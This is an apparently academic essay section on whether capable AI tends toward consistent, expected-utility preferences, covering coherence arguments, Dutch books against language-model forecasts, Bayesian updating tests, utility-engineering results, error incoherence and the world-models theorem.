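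Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. People still choose inconsistently between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. An AI with nothing like preferences would have no internal conflict to resolve, although its makers' preferences would still matter. Her argument therefore supports only a tendency towards consistency, which is less than premise 1 requires.

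### The cost of consistency

Adam Bales accepts that developers will put great effort into making AI capable, and that this effort should make it less exploitable. He doubts that the effort will make AI immune to exploitation, because immunity is less beneficial than it seems and has drawbacks.

Exploitable preferences harm an AI only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the means. For example, people who have none of a rare mineral cannot exploit an AI's circular preferences about it. Consistent preferences also don't protect an AI against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so a determined adversary can usually find another way to exploit it.

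The first of these points is weaker against Demski's version of the argument, because a dominated policy can waste resources without an adversary, as when an agent in the urn problem answers "urn 1" on red instead of blue. But it wastes them only in states where the dominating policy does strictly better. An agent that answers "urn 1" on yellow loses nothing if nobody ever uses urn 2.

One drawback Bales lists is that making an AI avoid dominated policies takes effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as teaching the AI about financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly also takes too much computation for an agent that describes the world in detail, since just a hundred yes-or-no facts give about 10³⁰ possible states. Using a coarser description or an approximation reduces the computation but loses some accuracy.

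An AI with inconsistent preferences may also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to get A rather than C, which the original AI regards as paying for a worse result. This possibility weakens the case for expecting self-improvement to remove every inconsistency.

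Bales also points to successful institutions that are exploitable in principle. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every director is consistent, yet such boards survive in competitive markets. He adds that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility than people do, perhaps because richer preferences have more ways to conflict. These analogies are only weak evidence about AI, but they show that an inconsistency can survive competition when nobody profits from it.

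An AI can avoid sure losses and still violate an axiom. For example, an AI that gives infinite weight to some disaster violates the continuity axiom. It would pay a penny to escape a risk of the disaster, whether the risk was 10% or one in a billion. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales suggests replacing the premise with the weaker claim that development will push AI towards approximate consistency, most strongly in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a serious danger.

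The finite complete class theorem can be extended to one version of this weaker premise. Suppose an AI's policy may be dominated, but no other policy beats it by more than ε in every state. The separating-plane argument, applied to the policy's risks minus ε, then gives a prior under which its average risk is within ε of the lowest possible, so the policy is nearly Bayes when ε is small. With many states, however, the premise is very weak, because a policy fails it only if some other policy does better by more than ε in all of them.

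### What training rewards

Developers train an AI by measuring its loss on a sample of tasks and adjusting it to reduce the average. Perfect training would produce the policy with the lowest average loss on those tasks. That policy would be Bayes by definition, with the frequencies of the tasks as its prior, so forecasting a Bayes policy would not require Wald's theorem.

But the policy could still be dominated, because the tasks may leave out some states. For example, the two rules that differ only in their answer to a yellow ball can be told apart only by draws from urn 2, the only source of yellow balls. If urn 2 supplies one draw in a million, a yellow ball turns up about once in a hundred million draws. The two rules will almost certainly score equally in a training run of a million draws, so which one the AI learns will depend on incidental features of its design. Training gives no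 reason to expect good behaviour in states it never samples, although an AI may generalize well to some of them.

Real training is also an imperfect search. A better policy may exist without anyone knowing it, as with the rule that dominates the positive-part estimator. Even a known improvement may be too small to detect. If scores vary by about 1 from trial to trial and a better policy raises the average by 0.001, it takes four million trials for the improvement to reach twice the standard error of the average.

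If developers score each answer separately, an AI may also answer each of several related questions sensibly but give answers that don't fit together, like the buyer of tickets on both heads and tails. Researchers have measured this in language models.

### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

The most direct evidence on premise 1 is in Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). They asked 15 models to forecast stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by betting at the models' stated probabilities. Each model saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, usually without the company's name, and gave the probability of each of 14 events, such as a return between zero and one standard deviation the next day. They asked each question in a separate session, as would happen if the questions came from different users. The main comparison covered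 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling within one standard deviation below zero, 0.3833 to it falling within one standard deviation above zero, and 0.8167 to it falling in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each range from the model and sell it a third of a ticket on the combined range. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

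These forecasts are dominated in Wald's sense if the loss is the total squared error. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent and reduces the total squared error by about 0.0004, whichever range the return falls in. That reduction is less than 0.1% of the total, so the model's forecasts here were almost as good as the ones that dominate them.

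The models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' mean squared errors were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, as we would expect if the pressures behind premise 1 were operating. But a developer comparing the models on these data could clearly separate only 32 of the 105 pairs by accuracy, compared with 101 by guaranteed profit.

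Consistency also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. The guaranteed profit rose when they added questions that covered two stocks together or showed the model a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the profit tenfold. A model that looks consistent on a few simple questions may therefore be much less consistent on a large set of connected ones. Paleka and colleagues had already shown that one can improve inconsistent forecasts, on average across events, whatever the outcome.

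Removing the inconsistency would not make a forecaster good. A forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would offer bettors no sure profit, and no other forecaster would dominate it under squared error.

### Do language models update as Bayesians?

Before seeing new evidence, a Bayesian can't expect it to move its forecast in a particular direction on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this fact to test models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it generate many sequences of further tosses, one toss at a time. The generated tosses contain no information about the real coin, so a Bayesian's forecast should stay the same on average.

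When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more fell outside it. In a similar test with readings from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Greater capability didn't always help, since GPT-4 did worse on the coin test than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the later models' training to follow instructions may explain this.

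A model that fails the test by drifting is dominated under log loss as a forecaster of whole sequences, because it must give different probabilities to some sequences that contain the same tosses in a different order. The forecaster who treated heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads differently was dominated for the same reason. A model that passes the test may still be dominated, like the forecaster who announces the observed frequency of heads.

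Newer models are much better at updating their beliefs when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating in a game of 20 questions and in ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory where the model has to identify a protein from experiments. ProteinWorld uses invented names and randomly generated probabilities so that the model can't rely on what it has read. They gave the model a prior and compared its later beliefs with the exact Bayesian answer. Models generally violated Bayes's theorem when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and remained consistent over ten or more observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no simple formula.

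That is good evidence that language models can reason as Bayesians. It is weaker evidence that they have priors of their own, because the experimenters supplied the prior in the comparison with the exact answer. A model could solve every such problem correctly and still answer related questions inconsistently in separate conversations, and Andrews and Sarkar tested for that inconsistency.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much a model can be made to lose if it updates inconsistently. If D is the total variation distance between the model's present forecast and the forecast it should expect to hold after updating, the largest share of the model's wealth that a bettor can be certain of taking is D/(1 + D). For D = 0.1, that is about 9%. The paper notes that such a loss doesn't imply that either forecast is inaccurate. The bettor has to trade with the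 model both before and after it updates, so Bales's question of who would exploit the weakness applies here too.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The best-known evidence that AI is becoming more consistent is about preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, and checked how well the utilities predicted other choices.

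The fit improved steadily as models grew. Circular preferences among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

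These results count against the view that models' stated preferences are just noise. But they concern transitivity, and a model can have transitive preferences without avoiding dominated policies. Any procedure that scores each outcome separately avoids cycles, even if it scores outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so the experiment could not distinguish a real preference from a forced choice between options the model can't rank. Offering slightly improved versions of one option would test this better, as with the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar. The choices were also hypothetical, so the models had nothing to gain or lose.

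One result suggests the opposite. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of money falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. The fit was better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models give considerable weight to the future, but hyperbolic discounting is also a standard source of inconsistency.

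Suppose an agent discounts a sum of money that is n months away by dividing it by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,090 next month (valued at $991). But it prefers $1,090 in 13 months (valued at $474) to $1,000 in 12 months (valued at $455). It would pay a dollar today to switch from the 12-month payment to the 13-month one and another dollar a year from now to switch back, leaving it $2 worse off than if it had never switched. A model with GPT-4o's pattern of answers faces the same problem if it would give those answers again a year later and doesn't plan ahead. Greater scale can therefore make a model's preferences more consistent in one respect and less consistent in another.

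### Errors that vary between attempts

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of consistency. They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into *bias*, the part that is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, the part that changes. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". They tested three frontier models that newer ones have since overtaken (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), as well as Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety.

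Longer attempts had a higher share of variance on every kind of task. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but when the researchers split the attempts at each task by length, the longer half still had a higher share of variance, with about the same accuracy. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share of variance on easy questions and a similar or higher share on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

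An estimator can perform better than another and still count as more incoherent, because variance makes up a larger share of its error. An estimator that is always wrong by 2 has a mean squared error of 4, none of it from variance. One whose errors average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, has a mean squared error of 1.25, 80% of it from variance.

Variance is connected to dominance. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias stayed the same. Under squared error or log loss, the expected loss of such an average is never higher than that of a single attempt, whatever the truth is, and it is lower when the attempts differ in ways that affect the loss. So relying on a single attempt is a dominated policy if further attempts have no drawbacks. But 32 attempts need 32 times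 the computing, and an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again. When the loss includes these drawbacks, the single attempt may be undominated.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for tasks with well-defined correct answers, the only kind for which they could measure bias. They add that if developers train an AI on the wrong objective, the resulting error could come to make up most of its total error as the AI becomes more capable, because the other errors shrink.

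### What a competent agent has to know

Another approach starts from an agent's competence, without assuming that it avoids dominated policies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can recover this model.

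The environment has finitely many situations. The agent can see which one it is in and can get from any of them to any other. It receives a goal with up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a lever works. The agent can press button A and then succeed if the lever works at most k times in 100 pulls, or press button B and then succeed if it works more than k times. If the lever works 70% of the time, an optimal agent presses B for every k up to 69 and A for every k from 70. The point at which it switches reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability,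 the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

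The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach in its next step, but whose choices give no information about the probabilities. The original theorem also assumes that the agent never randomizes and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize in a fully visible environment, its version of the theorem requires δ to be below 1/2 and gives a less accurate estimate, but the error still goes to zero as the goals get longer.

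This theorem is more informative about capable AI than Wald's in one respect, because it concerns what the agent has learned about the real world. One can fit a prior and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. The theorem also applies to dominated agents. For example, an agent that succeeds at every goal exactly 90% as often as an optimal agent is dominated, but its choices still contain an accurate model.

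A predictive model is still much less than a single prior and utility function. A prior assigns probabilities to different ways the world might be, whereas the theorem recovers transition probabilities for one environment, which the agent must already have learned to perform well. The theorem therefore doesn't show how the agent would weigh two possible environments before it knew which was real. Richens and colleagues note that their method can recover an agent's own beliefs about its environment if the agent acts almost optimally given those beliefs, but this assumes that the agent has such beliefs.

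The theorem also implies nothing about what the agent wants, because the observer supplies every goal and the agent pursues whichever one it receives. We can infer from its choices how likely it is to achieve each goal, but not how it would trade one goal against another or what it would do if nobody gave it a goal.
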